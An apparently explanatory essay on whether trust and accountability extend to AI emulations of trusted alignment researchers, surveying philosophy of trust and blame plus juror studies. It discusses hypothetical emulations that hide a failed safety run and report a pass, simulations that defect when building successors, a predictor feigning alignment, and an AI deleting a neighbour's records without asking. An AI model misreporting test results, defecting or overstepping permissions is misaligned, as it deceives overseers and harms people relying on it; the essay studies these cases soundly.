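# Blame, answerability and trust when work is handed to an AI emulation of a trusted person

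## What does it mean to hand work to an emulation of someone you trust?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and a large part of it is alignment research, which looks for ways to make a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Progress is limited by how many hours skilled researchers can work, and several people in the field have proposed giving some of the work to AI systems. Some of these proposals would use emulations of particular researchers. An emulation is an AI system built to think or act as a particular person would. The person it imitates is the original, and each running copy is an instance. A laboratory that depends on one careful researcher could run fifty instances of her emulation and give them the work it would have given to her.

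Colleagues know the researcher and have seen her work, and they hope their confidence in her will extend to a system that does what she would do. Whether it can depends on what that confidence consists of. To rely on a person or thing is to plan on the supposition that they will do something, and people rely on bridges and clocks as well as colleagues. Trust is reliance plus a further attitude that people take toward persons but not tools. Philosophers dispute what this attitude is, though on one family of accounts it includes a readiness to feel betrayed. People who trust a colleague can usually also call her to account, but it is unclear whether they could do the same with her emulation.

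### Why supporters expect the trust to carry over

The plainest argument for handing work to an emulation compares it with the people it imitates. On the AI Alignment Forum, johnswentworth asks what would happen if someone simulated a group of alignment researchers and had them solve the alignment problem, and answers that the simulation would do no worse than the researchers themselves. It would share their flaws, but everyone was going to depend on those flawed people anyway. It could also run faster than real time, so the simulated researchers would have more time to work. The argument assumes that training produces a system that imitates the person, rather than one with its own aims that imitates her only while doing so serves those aims. johnswentworth grants this assumption for the sake of discussion and still finds serious difficulties.

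The post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* begins with a thought experiment in which someone scans a person's brain and runs the copy at high speed. The copy is more capable than the original, yet it would probably still care about her, her family and friends, and the problems she was working on. If so, a more capable agent can be aligned with a less capable one, at least in principle. The post separates a weak claim, that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, from a strong one, that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible. The post is confident of the weak claim but treats the strong one as roughly true of only some people. An emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might turn on its original, and even a well-treated one would tend to drift away from her way of thinking unless it kept studying her.

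The post also predicts that people would trust their own emulations far more readily than they trust ChatGPT, but its argument fits the laboratory's situation less well than it first appears to. Ana, for example, has a reason to trust her own emulation because it cares about the same things she does. Her colleagues do not share all of those concerns, and they trust her because of her record and their dealings with her. The post explicitly advocates only alignment between one system and one person.

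*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* adds a safeguard that does not depend on the character of the person being emulated. Its example is "Eliezer sims", simulations of the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. These could create a varied population of further simulations, each likely to go wrong in a slightly different way, so that they could notice and repair one another's faults. The checks might be lie detection on a simulation's internal workings or ordinary tests of its behaviour. The post also considers whether a simulation might do six-month tasks safely and then defect when asked to create its successor. The post suggests that developers might detect such a plan, but it does not claim to know that the simulations could repair one another.

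### Three kinds of emulation

People use "emulation" for three kinds of system that share little beyond their purpose. A brain emulation would copy the working structure of someone's brain into software and run it. A trained emulation is a model that developers fit to the record of a person's work and choices until it predicts what she would do. A role-played emulation is a general model, such as a commercial chatbot, told to answer as that person and perhaps given some of her writing.

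Brain emulation gives the strongest reason to extend trust in a person to a copy of her, because the copy would preserve the mechanism that produced her judgements. It would approach problems she had never met with the same brain she would use. johnswentworth calls this the ideal version of the plan, but nobody has made such a copy of a human being.

Training a model to emulate a person may not produce a faithful simulation of her. Yudkowsky has compared a system that predicts a person to an alien actress playing her, who has to be cleverer than the person to predict what she will do next. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts the argument and explains it in terms of computation. A program that simulates a person can produce one sample of her behaviour by running once. But training usually scores the model on the probability it gave to the action she took, and working out that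 probability may require the statistics of many runs. This harder task may favour a powerful general predictor over a faithful simulation, and such a predictor could match the person on familiar problems but depart from her on new ones.

The post's remedy, still only a sketch, is to make prediction easier. Predicting a fully deterministic agent takes as much computation as simulating it, so the author would give the model detailed recordings of the person's brain activity along with her actions. Fresh recordings would let the model read off a choice she had already made, so the developers would supply older and older ones as training went on. They would also begin with an untrained network, since a large existing model might start out far cleverer than the person. The author thinks the biggest obstacle is arranging the training so that the model only ever has to predict the human, not the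 outside world, and expects the method to yield less capability for the computation it uses than current ways of building AI.

Role-play avoids that labour but has a different weakness. johnswentworth imagines prompting a GPT-style model for a johnswentworth post from the year 2050. A model that stays close to the existing posts will uselessly repeat them, while one that extrapolates well may predict that an AI will have taken over before 2050 and return what such an AI would write while posing as johnswentworth. The prompt selects among texts that the model predicts are likely in the actual world, so it does not rule out a takeover. Asking for work from the near future is safer, and a commenter on johnswentworth's post suggested that the system could occasionally consult the living researcher to check its predictions.

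Trained and role-played emulations of real people exist in modest forms in late 2026. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) describe models that imitate living, recently dead or historical people. Proposed uses include teaching, grief support, medical decisions and continuing someone's unfinished projects. They write that, depending on its training, such a model can reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology, values and communication style. They list misrepresentation among the risks and recommend treating the duplicates as tools for particular contexts.

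Aspects and signs are much less than a research judgement. How well a duplicate predicts its original depends heavily on what it is asked to predict. It will do best where the record is extensive, as with turns of phrase and opinions the original has stated many times. A safety assessment calls for Ana's judgement where there is little record to draw on, on an odd result that she has never seen. A high score on familiar material would be weak evidence that the emulation would judge that result as she would. The laboratory would do better to give Ana and her emulation the same new test records, keep them apart, and count how often their verdicts differ.

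### The automated researchers in use now

Researchers at some laboratories already delegate alignment research to AI, but this differs from the plan just described. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report on agents that run on Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.8, not on an emulation of a trusted person. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten known faults in AI models, such as deception or flattery of the user. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed its own, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. Every round began as a fresh session, with a memory file to carry over what the agent had tried.

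None of these agents was a copy of a particular person. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers supplied thirty written ideas, which the team used as a baseline and as starting points for some runs. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had offered ideas. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans had no chance to revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

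The more important point for emulations is that confidence in these agents came from public benchmarks, a test the agents never saw, a check that the trained model had kept its general abilities, and a monitor that read the agents' code, so nobody had to trust their character. Much alignment research has no such benchmark, so a laboratory still relies on the judgement of people it knows, which is why an emulation of one of them looks attractive.

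### The case of Ana's report

Ana is a careful researcher at an AI laboratory, and her colleagues trust her. The laboratory needs a safety assessment of a new system before releasing it, and gives the work to Ana's emulation. One of the test runs fails. The emulation omits the failed run and reports a pass, and the laboratory relies on that report to release the system.

The story leaves open which of the three kinds of emulation the laboratory was using and why the run is missing. The emulation may have mis-sorted a file, classed the run as a faulty measurement, or produced whatever report would let the system pass. If Ana had written the report herself, the reason for the omission would matter a great deal to her colleagues, and moral philosophy has a well-developed account of why.

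### Two ways of dealing with someone

The account comes from *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. In Strawson's example, someone treads on your hand. It hurts just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt, but you will resent the contemptuous act in a way that you will not resent the accident. You are responding to the quality of his will, which is the regard or disregard for you that his action expresses. Strawson calls such responses reactive attitudes, and they include gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings as well as resentment.

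Now let the foot belong to a two-year-old. You move your hand, and perhaps you think about how to teach the child to look where she steps. You have stopped dealing with the other party as someone who owes you regard and have begun to consider what to do about her. Dealing with someone as a party to a relationship, open to resentment and gratitude, is the participant stance. Dealing with someone as a thing to manage, treat or train is the objective stance. (Strawson also distinguishes pleas that excuse a single act from those that put the agent outside the reach of resentment altogether, a distinction that bears on whether blaming an emulation could be fitting.)

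The objective stance leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love. But Strawson holds that someone who takes it wholly cannot quarrel or reason with the other person, though he can still fight him, talk to him and even negotiate with him. People also take this stance towards normal adults as a relief from the strain of involvement, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity, but they cannot keep it up for long.

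Engineers who find the missing run and retrain Ana's emulation are taking the objective stance towards it. Strawson uses the word "trained" to describe how people treat someone they take that stance towards. A week earlier, the same engineers may have been speaking of the emulation as a colleague.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Holding someone responsible can mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the distinction between attributability and accountability to Gary Watson. David Shoemaker added answerability as a separate sense in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). The case where Ana writes the report herself shows how the three differ.

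- **Attributability:** the action expresses the agent's own character or values. If Ana dropped the run because she cares more about the release date than about the truth, the omission reveals something about her, and her colleagues may think less of her for it.
- **Answerability:** others can fairly ask the agent for the reasons on which she acted. Ana's colleagues may ask her what she took to justify leaving the run out.
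- **Accountability:** others may demand an account from the agent, judge it, and impose a sanction.

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Angela Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of responsibility, rather than one of three. On her view, being responsible for something means being open in principle to a demand to justify it. Nobody is responsible for their height, because someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can only be asking for a cause.

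Much of the dispute concerns two examples Shoemaker invented about a married couple. In one, George gives Martha carnations, the flowers she likes least, on every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has had several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable in the first case but accountable in the second. Smith replies that George is answerable for his conduct in the same sense in both cases, and that the affairs are simply a worse failing. She points out that Martha might lose her temper over the carnations too, and that this wouldn't change George's responsibility.

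Whether Shoemaker or Smith is right matters for emulations. If Shoemaker is right, an emulation might be responsible in one sense but not in another. Its omission might express values it had taken over from Ana, for example, even though nobody could sanction it. If Smith is right, an emulation is not morally responsible at all if it makes no sense to demand justification from it, however closely it resembles Ana. Distinguishing the senses is useful even to someone who sides with Smith, because the practices can fail separately. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that, on a view with several forms of responsibility, having someone to provide answers does not guarantee having someone to hold to account.

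Accountability also has a more institutional definition, which suits a laboratory better than a marriage. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wrote it for the officials and agencies of the European Union. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning the person or body entitled to an account, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The relationship has three parts:

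1. **Information.** The actor is under an obligation to tell the forum what it did and, where something went wrong, to explain and justify it.
2. **Discussion.** The forum can question the actor and challenge both the information and the conduct.
3. **Sanction.** The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives much the same sequence that scholars usually give. Scholars have disagreed about whether the third part, the possibility of a sanction, is essential. Bovens argues that it is, because without it an actor is only supplying information and is under no real obligation. The forum need not impose a sanction. Bovens prefers the broader word "consequences", which covers a fine or a forced resignation and also the damage that a public hearing can do to a career.

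He also insists that transparency is not enough, since publishing records does not by itself make any particular forum responsible for scrutinising them. Complete logs from Ana's emulation would supply some of the information, but not the justification, the discussion or the sanction.

With Ana herself, the laboratory would have all three. If she had left out the failed run and reported a pass, her colleagues would resent it, especially because they had stopped checking her work. They would show her the test records and demand an explanation, and they would keep asking until they had one they could accept or knew there was none. They would then penalize her by taking her off safety assessments, perhaps dismissing her, and telling the next laboratory why.

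## Does trusting someone require being able to feel betrayed by them?

Ana's colleagues would probably feel betrayed if she hid a failed run, but not if a faulty sensor lost the run's data, however much trouble that caused. Several philosophers use this contrast to distinguish trust from reliance. If they are right, and if feeling betrayed by an emulation would always be a mistake, the laboratory can rely on Ana's emulation but cannot properly trust it.

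The modern discussion begins with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the distinction with someone who walks past your door every day at five to twelve. You start to treat this as the signal to leave for your class. If she does not pass one day, you may be disappointed, but you have no complaint against her. If she had promised to knock and did not, you would feel betrayed, because you had trusted her.

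Baier thought that people who trust rely on another person's good will, whereas people who merely rely may be counting on habit, fear or even ill will. One of her examples is an advertiser who, in the version Cogley gives in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, expects customers to transfer their liking for attractive models to the product. Customers who don't buy it have not betrayed her. But Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for his professionalism and expect no good will from him, and Nguyen reports that most philosophers have since given up Baier's emphasis on good will. They have kept the possibility of betrayal as the sign that someone trusts.

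### The hand and the rope

In 1994, Richard Holton made that sign part of his definition of trust. On his account, to trust someone to do something is to rely on her from Strawson's participant stance, ready to feel betrayed if she doesn't do it and grateful if she does. The definition requires only this readiness, so you can trust someone without ever having either feeling.

In Holton's example, you are rock climbing and can take either your partner's hand or the rope, and you think they are equally reliable. You still have an extra reason to take the hand, because doing so means trusting your partner, which brings the two of you a little closer.

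Holton also thinks that people can decide to trust. In an exercise common in drama classes, someone stands in a circle of people, closes her eyes and lets herself fall backward. Holton says she may decide to trust the others to catch her even if she is very unsure that they will. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, accepts the participant stance but rejects the idea that people can decide to trust. On Hieronymi's account, the woman trusts the others fully if she believes that they will catch her. If she is in doubt and falls because the group needs the exercise to go well, she only entrusts herself to them.

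Hieronymi illustrates the difference by imagining that you and she have agreed to meet for dinner. You then learn that all her friends are celebrating at her favourite restaurant that evening. You doubt that she will come, but you go anyway. When she arrives and hears this, your doubt bothers her more than your decision to come impresses her. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* likewise treats trust as a belief held from the participant stance. People can rely on someone because doing so is worthwhile, but they cannot trust someone for that reason.

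A laboratory that is short of researchers might give the safety assessment to Ana's emulation because Ana is busy, the release date is close, and fifty instances can work through the night. These reasons might justify handing over the work, but they have nothing to do with whether the report will be honest. On Hieronymi's view, they therefore cannot be reasons for trusting the emulation, and the more the laboratory has to rely on them, the less it trusts the emulation.

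### The trickster

Holton's extra condition is meant to exclude the confidence man, who relies on his victim, often on her kindness, but does not trust her.

Cogley gives a harder case, using Bernie Madoff, the American financier whose investment fraud took in many people who thought him a friend. Suppose Madoff tells a prospective investor that he has raised nearly all the money for a wonderful opportunity and is counting on her for the rest. He believes she is kind and will be moved by the thought that he is counting on her. He is relying on her good will, which is what Baier requires for trust. He also comes very close to meeting Karen Jones's stricter condition, that someone who trusts expects the other person to be moved by the very fact of being counted on. Yet he does not trust her. If she declines, he will look for another victim, and if he complained that she had betrayed him, we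 would think him unreasonable.

The participant stance is supposed to explain why this is not trust, but Cogley argues that it doesn't. He mainly criticises Hieronymi's version, which says that someone who trusts you bases their expectations of what you will do on your reasons, much as you form expectations about your own future by considering what you have reason to do. Cogley replies with the example of a road junction where every driver must stop. When he arrives first, he relies on the other drivers to let him go first because he knows their reasons for doing so, which are to avoid accidents and fines. If one of them pulls out ahead of him, he may be angry, but she has not betrayed him, even if she told him her reasons that morning when he was interviewing drivers for the city. Madoff may also know his victim's reasons very well and may have heard them from her.

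This is a good objection to defining the participant stance by attention to someone's reasons. It is less damaging to Holton, who defines the stance by a readiness to feel such things as betrayal, because Madoff as Cogley describes him has no such readiness. But a vainer swindler might sincerely feel betrayed by every investor who turned him down, and by Holton's definition he would have trusted them all. To exclude him, Holton would have to require that the feeling be justified and explain what justifies it.

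On Cogley's account, someone who trusts you believes that you owe him good will because of your relationship. Friendship is the clearest example. If you treat a friend badly, he can reproach you by asking "Aren't we friends?", because friendship gives each of you a claim on the other. To feel betrayed is to be angry, sad or disgusted at the breach of such a relationship. Madoff knows that his pretended friendship gives him no claim on his victim, so he does not trust her. Cogley leaves open which other relationships carry the same claim, including whether the relationship between doctor and patient does.

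On Cogley's account, Ana's colleagues at the laboratory might be able to rely on an emulation of her without being able to trust it. An emulation that inherited Ana's concern for them might work hard because it knew they were counting on it. But their claim on Ana comes from years of dealing with her, and the emulation may have been running for only an hour. If they made it to exploit that concern, they would be relying on good will that it didn't owe them, as Madoff does, even if they never lied to it. They could trust it in Cogley's sense only if their own relationship with it gave them a claim to its good will.

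On Katherine Hawley's account, as Nguyen summarises it, to trust someone is to take her to have made a commitment and to rely on her to fulfil it, and she betrays you if she fails to live up to it. The account easily explains the trickster case, since his victim never made a commitment to invest. It also suits a workplace, because it doesn't require good will or friendship. Ana accepted the job of reporting every test run, and her colleagues can hold her to that without being her friends. The account is harder to apply to her emulation. A brain emulation made from a scan of Ana would remember accepting the job, but remembering her promise might not bind the copy to keep it. The laboratory could ask each instance to make its own commitment, but this would help only if an emulation of that kind can commit itself to anything.

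### Betrayed or only let down?

Baier's claim is milder than the view that others built on it. She wrote that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes later philosophers for ignoring the middle possibility, being let down, and gives several cases in which someone breaches trust without betraying anybody. A goalkeeper trusts a defender to stop the ball at the near post, and the defender misses it. A journal editor trusts an author to submit a paper by an agreed date, and the author never does. The editor may resent this, but feeling betrayed would be out of place. If the author had finished the paper and sent it to a rival journal, the editor might well feel betrayed, because their joint enterprise required loyalty.

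On this account, to trust someone is to make yourself reliant on her within a collaboration, and she can betray you only if the collaboration depends on loyalty. Hieronymi partly anticipates this point, since she grants that ordinary speakers reserve "betrayal" for matters of some importance and says that she uses the word in a somewhat technical sense. The disagreement is therefore partly about a word, but it has a substantial consequence for the laboratory, which needs to be able to complain that someone who owed it a complete report did not deliver one, even without the intense feeling that belongs to love affairs and treason. This is the kind of complaint that the editor can make to an author who delivers late but that nobody can make to a sensor.

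### Cases of trust without betrayal

One recent critic of Holton makes a more radical objection, using three cases to argue that feelings of betrayal are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

- **The bank.** You trust your bank to hold your money and make your payments. Its server fails and your mortgage payment bounces. You may think less of the bank's competence and move your account, but it would be odd to feel betrayed.
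- **The parents and the teenager.** Parents lend their son the car while believing that he may well abuse their trust. They hope that being trusted will make him more trustworthy. Since they half expect him to fail, an ordinary failure does not betray them.
- **The cold marriage.** A wife has not trusted her husband for years and does not expect him to be faithful. She learns that he has a girlfriend, and she reasonably feels betrayed.

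The bank and car examples are meant to show that trust can exist without the feeling of betrayal. The marriage example is meant to show that a person can be justified in feeling betrayed by someone they didn't trust.

The cases prove less than the critic claims. A server failure is a lapse of competence, and a customer who doesn't feel betrayed by it may still be ready to feel betrayed if the bank gambles with her savings and lies about it. The critic allows that citizens can rightly feel betrayed by their government, so the feeling isn't limited to close relationships. In the case of the car, Hieronymi would say that the parents are entrusting it to their son without fully trusting him. The critic replies that they hold a relevant belief, that he is trustworthy to some degree and will become more so. But the critic also concedes that they might feel betrayed if he showed a deeper disregard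 for them, which suggests that they were already ready to feel that way.

The marriage is not a counterexample to Holton's definition, because he requires reliance as well as a readiness to feel betrayed, and the wife has stopped relying on her husband. Her case does count against inferring from a justified feeling of betrayal that there must have been trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* defends that inference with the example of Judas. Jesus expected Judas to betray him but kept him as an apostle, and so acted with trust in his loyalty even though he lacked the attitude of trust. Soldiers who surrender to an enemy they distrust do something similar. It is harder to find such trusting conduct in a wife who stays out of inertia.

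The critic's own account of trust is more useful than the cases. On this account, trust is a belief that someone will follow the norms of your relationship with her. When she seems to breach them, you make a forward-looking assessment of whether you should go on believing that she will keep to them, and a backward-looking assessment of what her conduct shows about her regard for the relationship. Feelings such as betrayal belong to the backward-looking assessment. Suppose a friend agrees to water your plants but kills them because she misreads "around 3 times" as three times a day instead of three times a week. You may be angry about the plants, but you need not trust her less or feel betrayed.

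The engineers who find the missing run have the same two assessments to make. They need to know whether the emulation's next report will be sound, which they can find out by testing it. They may also want to know whether it left the run out because it did not care about them. If the critic is right, only the first, forward-looking assessment concerns trust, so being unable to feel betrayed by the emulation would not stop the laboratory from trusting it. But the laboratory would still need a relationship with the emulation that was governed by norms. The critic admits that without norms, the mechanism of trust would look just like reliance.

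The critic also uses Holton's climbing example against him. If trust adds nothing to reliance except a closer relationship and the chance of feeling betrayed, a sensible climber whose life is at stake will choose the rope because, unlike a person, it can't be distracted or tempted to let go.

This is not quite a fair answer to Holton. He supposed that the hand and the rope were equally reliable, and a proper estimate of the hand's reliability already allows for birds and temptation, so counting them again changes the example. The answer is still right about the risk. A slightly better friendship is a poor reason to risk one's life, and it is easier to measure how much a rope will hold than to predict what a person will do.

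This advice is sound for a laboratory, but its use is limited. If an automated test and Ana's emulation have equally good records on a safety check, closer relations with the emulation are no reason to prefer it. Engineers can test a rope by loading it until it breaks, because a rope does one job. The laboratory wants Ana's judgement for odd results that no existing test covers, and it has no similarly tested alternative for that work.

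### Disappointed but not betrayed

Holton ties betrayal to disappointment. When you trust someone, you are ready to feel betrayed if she doesn't do what you relied on her to do. Hinchman (2017), in *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, distinguishes the two with an example. Andrew, out hiking, asks Bernice to use her pack to carry a leaf he likes. If she misjudges how fragile it is and crushes it, she has disappointed him but not betrayed him. If she leaves it on the ground and hopes he will forget about it, she has betrayed him. If she packs it safely while thinking he is an idiot and wanting only to shut him up, Andrew gets what he asked for, but Hinchman suggests that she may still have betrayed him.

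The separation also works in the other direction. In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman imagines a farmer, Ben, who has promised to harvest the crops of two absent friends, Albert and Andrew. Locusts descend on Ben's farm and on Albert's next door, and Ben fights them off instead of harvesting. He owes Andrew an apology but owes Albert only an explanation, because harvesting Albert's crops during the swarm would have damaged them more than leaving them in the ground. Albert trusted Ben to serve the purpose of the promise, and Ben did so by not harvesting.

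Hinchman concludes that when you trust someone, you risk her failing to respond to your needs in the way the two of you understood. In return, you gain a reason to rest assured. You can leave the matter to her and plan around it without first collecting evidence that she is reliable, so long as you would notice evidence that she is not. He does not think betrayal always calls for resentment, because someone who honestly misreads what her promise requires can betray the person she made it to without any ill will. He therefore keeps betrayal in his account of trust but separates it from Strawson's reactive attitudes.

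In the case of Ana's report, suppose the released system turns out to be perfectly safe, so the emulation's "pass" was correct and the laboratory suffered no harm. Hinchman holds that a person who tells you the truth by a lucky guess has still betrayed your trust, because she showed no concern for what you needed from her. On this view, the emulation betrayed the laboratory, which needed a verdict based on all the runs. If the emulation had instead missed the deadline because it stopped to investigate the failed run, it would have disappointed the laboratory without betraying it.

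Engineers could partly test for this kind of responsiveness by changing the circumstances so that following an instruction to the letter would defeat its purpose, then seeing what the emulation did. A good result would not be enough for Hinchman, because he also distinguishes an assurance from evidence. In another of his examples, a lost hiker watches a guide through binoculars, reads her lips as she mutters that the campsite is to the north, and sets off. He relies on her. If she had told him directly, he could have trusted her, because she would have been taking responsibility for his relying on her word. When a role-played emulation prints "I have checked every run", its readers can always treat the sentence as the hiker treats the muttering, as evidence to be judged by the system's record. To treat it as an assurance, they would have to suppose that something in the system can take responsibility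 for what it tells them.

### Trusting a rope after all

Nguyen rejects the assumption, common to most of these accounts, that people can trust only agents. An experienced climber, for example, trusts her rope. A nervous beginner also puts her weight on the rope, but the experienced climber has stopped asking whether it will hold, so she can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen calls this the unquestioning attitude. To trust something in this sense is to be disposed to accept immediately that it will do its job and to set aside questions about whether it will, though strong enough evidence can reopen them.

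People can take this attitude to a rope, a calendar program or the ground, and Nguyen thinks they can also feel betrayed by these things. He quotes an earthquake survivor who called being betrayed by the ground "the ultimate treachery". He thinks this happens because we let such things become part of how we think and act, so when one of them fails, we respond much as we do when our memory or our hands fail us.

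Nguyen attributes to Sanford Goldberg a rival explanation, that someone who feels betrayed by her phone is really directing the feeling at the company that made it. Nguyen answers that a climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after the falls it has held, and is not thinking about the manufacturer's intentions. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how their systems work. Neither reply shows that makers are free of blame when a product fails, and Nguyen does not say that they are. He also does not think that a rope deserves moral criticism. He offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside the forms that people direct at agents.

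This form of trust is also the most likely to get the laboratory into trouble. Ana's colleagues had stopped checking her work. If her emulation produced good reports for a few months, they would probably stop checking those too, whichever kind of emulation it was and whatever they believed about its motives. They would then trust it in Nguyen's sense and be shocked by the missing run, but their shock would not mean there was anyone they could question about it.

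Nguyen's account allows some caution. He describes a memory researcher, Esi, who studies how fallible memory is but still accepts without question her own memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a laboratory could audit an emulation's general accuracy while accepting its individual reports. The audit would catch a system that often drops runs, but it could easily miss one that dropped a single run from the report that mattered.

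### What the accounts imply for AI

Trust probably does not strictly require being able to feel betrayed. The late author and the careless defender breach trust without betraying anyone, and Hinchman's farmer fails to do what he promised without betraying his neighbour. But most accounts that reject or loosen the requirement replace it with something similar, such as a norm, a commitment or a part in a joint enterprise. Except in Nguyen's sense of trust, people who trust believe that the other party owes them something. Experiments can test whether people feel betrayed by machines, but such feelings would not show that a machine owed them anything.

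According to a familiar argument against trusting AI, an AI system has no good will and cannot be responsible for what it does, so it cannot owe anyone anything, and people can only rely on it, not trust it. Some philosophers would reject the last step. Hinchman calls them reductionists, because they think that trusting someone is simply believing her reliable in the relevant way. On their view, people can trust an AI system with a good record, but they can also trust a good thermometer, so the distinction between Ana and the sensor disappears.

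Whether the argument succeeds depends on the kind of emulation. A faithful brain emulation would have whatever working structure leads Ana to care about her colleagues and keep her word. Someone who denied that it had good will would have to say that good will also requires something the copy lacks, perhaps conscious feeling. The premise about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because there might be no way to sanction an emulation even if it shared Ana's reasons and understood exactly what it had agreed to do.

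A trained emulation's good will is more doubtful, because a system can learn to predict what a caring person would do without caring about anyone. The argument is strongest for a role-played emulation, since the same model will play a careless researcher just as easily as a careful one if the instructions change. People can still trust such a system. Madoff's clients trusted him, although he had no good will towards them. A laboratory might likewise trust a chatbot that plays Ana, but its trust would rest on the false belief that the chatbot has good will towards it.

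The verdicts below concern whether the laboratory could trust the emulation without making that kind of mistake.

| Account | What trust requires | Verdict on Ana's emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Reliance on the other's good will | Plausible for a faithful brain emulation, doubtful for a trained one, mistaken for a role-played one |
| Holton | Reliance, with a readiness to feel betrayed | Depends on whether it would make sense to resent the emulation |
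| Hieronymi | Belief that the other will act, with the risk of betrayal | As for Holton, and a shortage of researchers is no reason to trust it |
| Cogley | Belief that the other owes you good will | Only if the emulation has a relationship of its own with the laboratory |
| Hawley | Reliance on the other to meet a commitment | Only if the emulation can make a commitment or inherit Ana's |
| *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* | Reliance within a collaboration | Yes, if it can be a partner in the work and not only a tool for it |
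| Holton's recent critic | Belief that the other will follow the norms of the relationship | Yes, if there is such a relationship, even if nobody could feel betrayed |
| Hinchman | Reliance on the other's responsiveness to your needs, most clearly when she has given an assurance | Possible if it responds to the purpose of the task and can stand behind its word |
| Nguyen | Not questioning whether the thing will do its job | Yes for all three kinds, but this gives nobody to call to account |

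## Do people in fact feel betrayed by machines and blame them?

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can owe anyone anything, but psychologists can find out how people react when one fails. One way is to describe a harm, list everyone involved, including the AI system, and ask people to divide the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with 199 American adults, whom they recruited online to act as mock jurors. (The first author is not the philosopher who wrote about trusting ropes.)

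Each juror judged two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to speed up his website. The system deletes old records to free server space without asking him. Most of the records belong to a neighbour's shop, which loses $100,000. In another, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers, and the friend loses his book deal. The other two involve a diet plan and a cloned voice used in a fake kidnapping. The jurors first split the fault among the AI system, the company that deployed it, the person who used it and the victim. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

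Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one. About 40 percent of the answers on the novel and 37 percent of those on the deleted records blamed the system. The share was 16 percent for the kidnapping, where nobody could show that the AI recording was the one the scammer played, and under 10 percent for the diet plan, which was safe and carried a warning. Seeing the AI system on the list may have prompted some jurors to blame it, but it was on the list in all four cases, so this can't explain the difference between them.

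Jurors meant different things when they blamed the system. One gave it 65 percent of the fault for the lost records because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company. Another gave it 35 percent but added that the system could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. The first juror treated the system as a culprit in its own right, while the second came close to describing a faulty product.

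### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot take it

Three of the jurors first gave the same answer about the novel, but disagreed once they could no longer blame the AI system.

| Percentage of fault | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | not allowed |
| Second answer, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | not allowed |
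| Second answer, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | not allowed |

Juror A moved all of the system's 15 points to the company. Juror B divided each of the other three parties' shares by 0.85, which kept them in proportion and brought the total back to 100. Juror C lowered the company's share and gave the author and the editor much more than their proportional shares.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where fault that jurors had placed on the AI system shifts to the victim or the user. How common it is depends on where the fault should have gone. If the company should take all of it, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73 percent). If the remaining parties should share it in proportion, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The lower figure is better evidence that people look for someone else to blame, because a juror who only wanted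 the numbers to add up would divide the fault in proportion, as juror B did.

These jurors were giving a verdict, which does not require resentment. The researchers had trained them to find fault only where a party had failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without that failure, and the harm was foreseeable. A juror could apply those tests calmly and arrive at 15 percent. The results therefore show that a substantial minority of people will treat an AI system as a party that can be at fault, but not that they feel towards it what Ana's colleagues would feel towards her.

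### When a human and a machine do the same thing

The mock jurors never compared an AI system with a person who had done the same thing. Other researchers have, mostly using car crashes, with mixed results. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews this work. People blame a self-driving car that crashes on its own more than they blame a human driver for a comparable crash, and they judge the crash to be more severe. But when a partly automated car and its human driver both fail to steer away from a pedestrian, people usually blame the human more. People are also less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does. Nguyen and colleagues cite a non-driving experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a similar degree.

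Bonnefon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why the pattern for crashes reverses when the human and the car fail together. People may be hard on a car that fails alone partly because they expect so much of it. In a representative sample of American drivers, the median respondent claimed to be among the best quarter of drivers and thought that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. These drivers demanded that self-driving cars be far safer than the average human driver actually is, so they could easily see a mistake they would forgive in a neighbour as a defect in a car.

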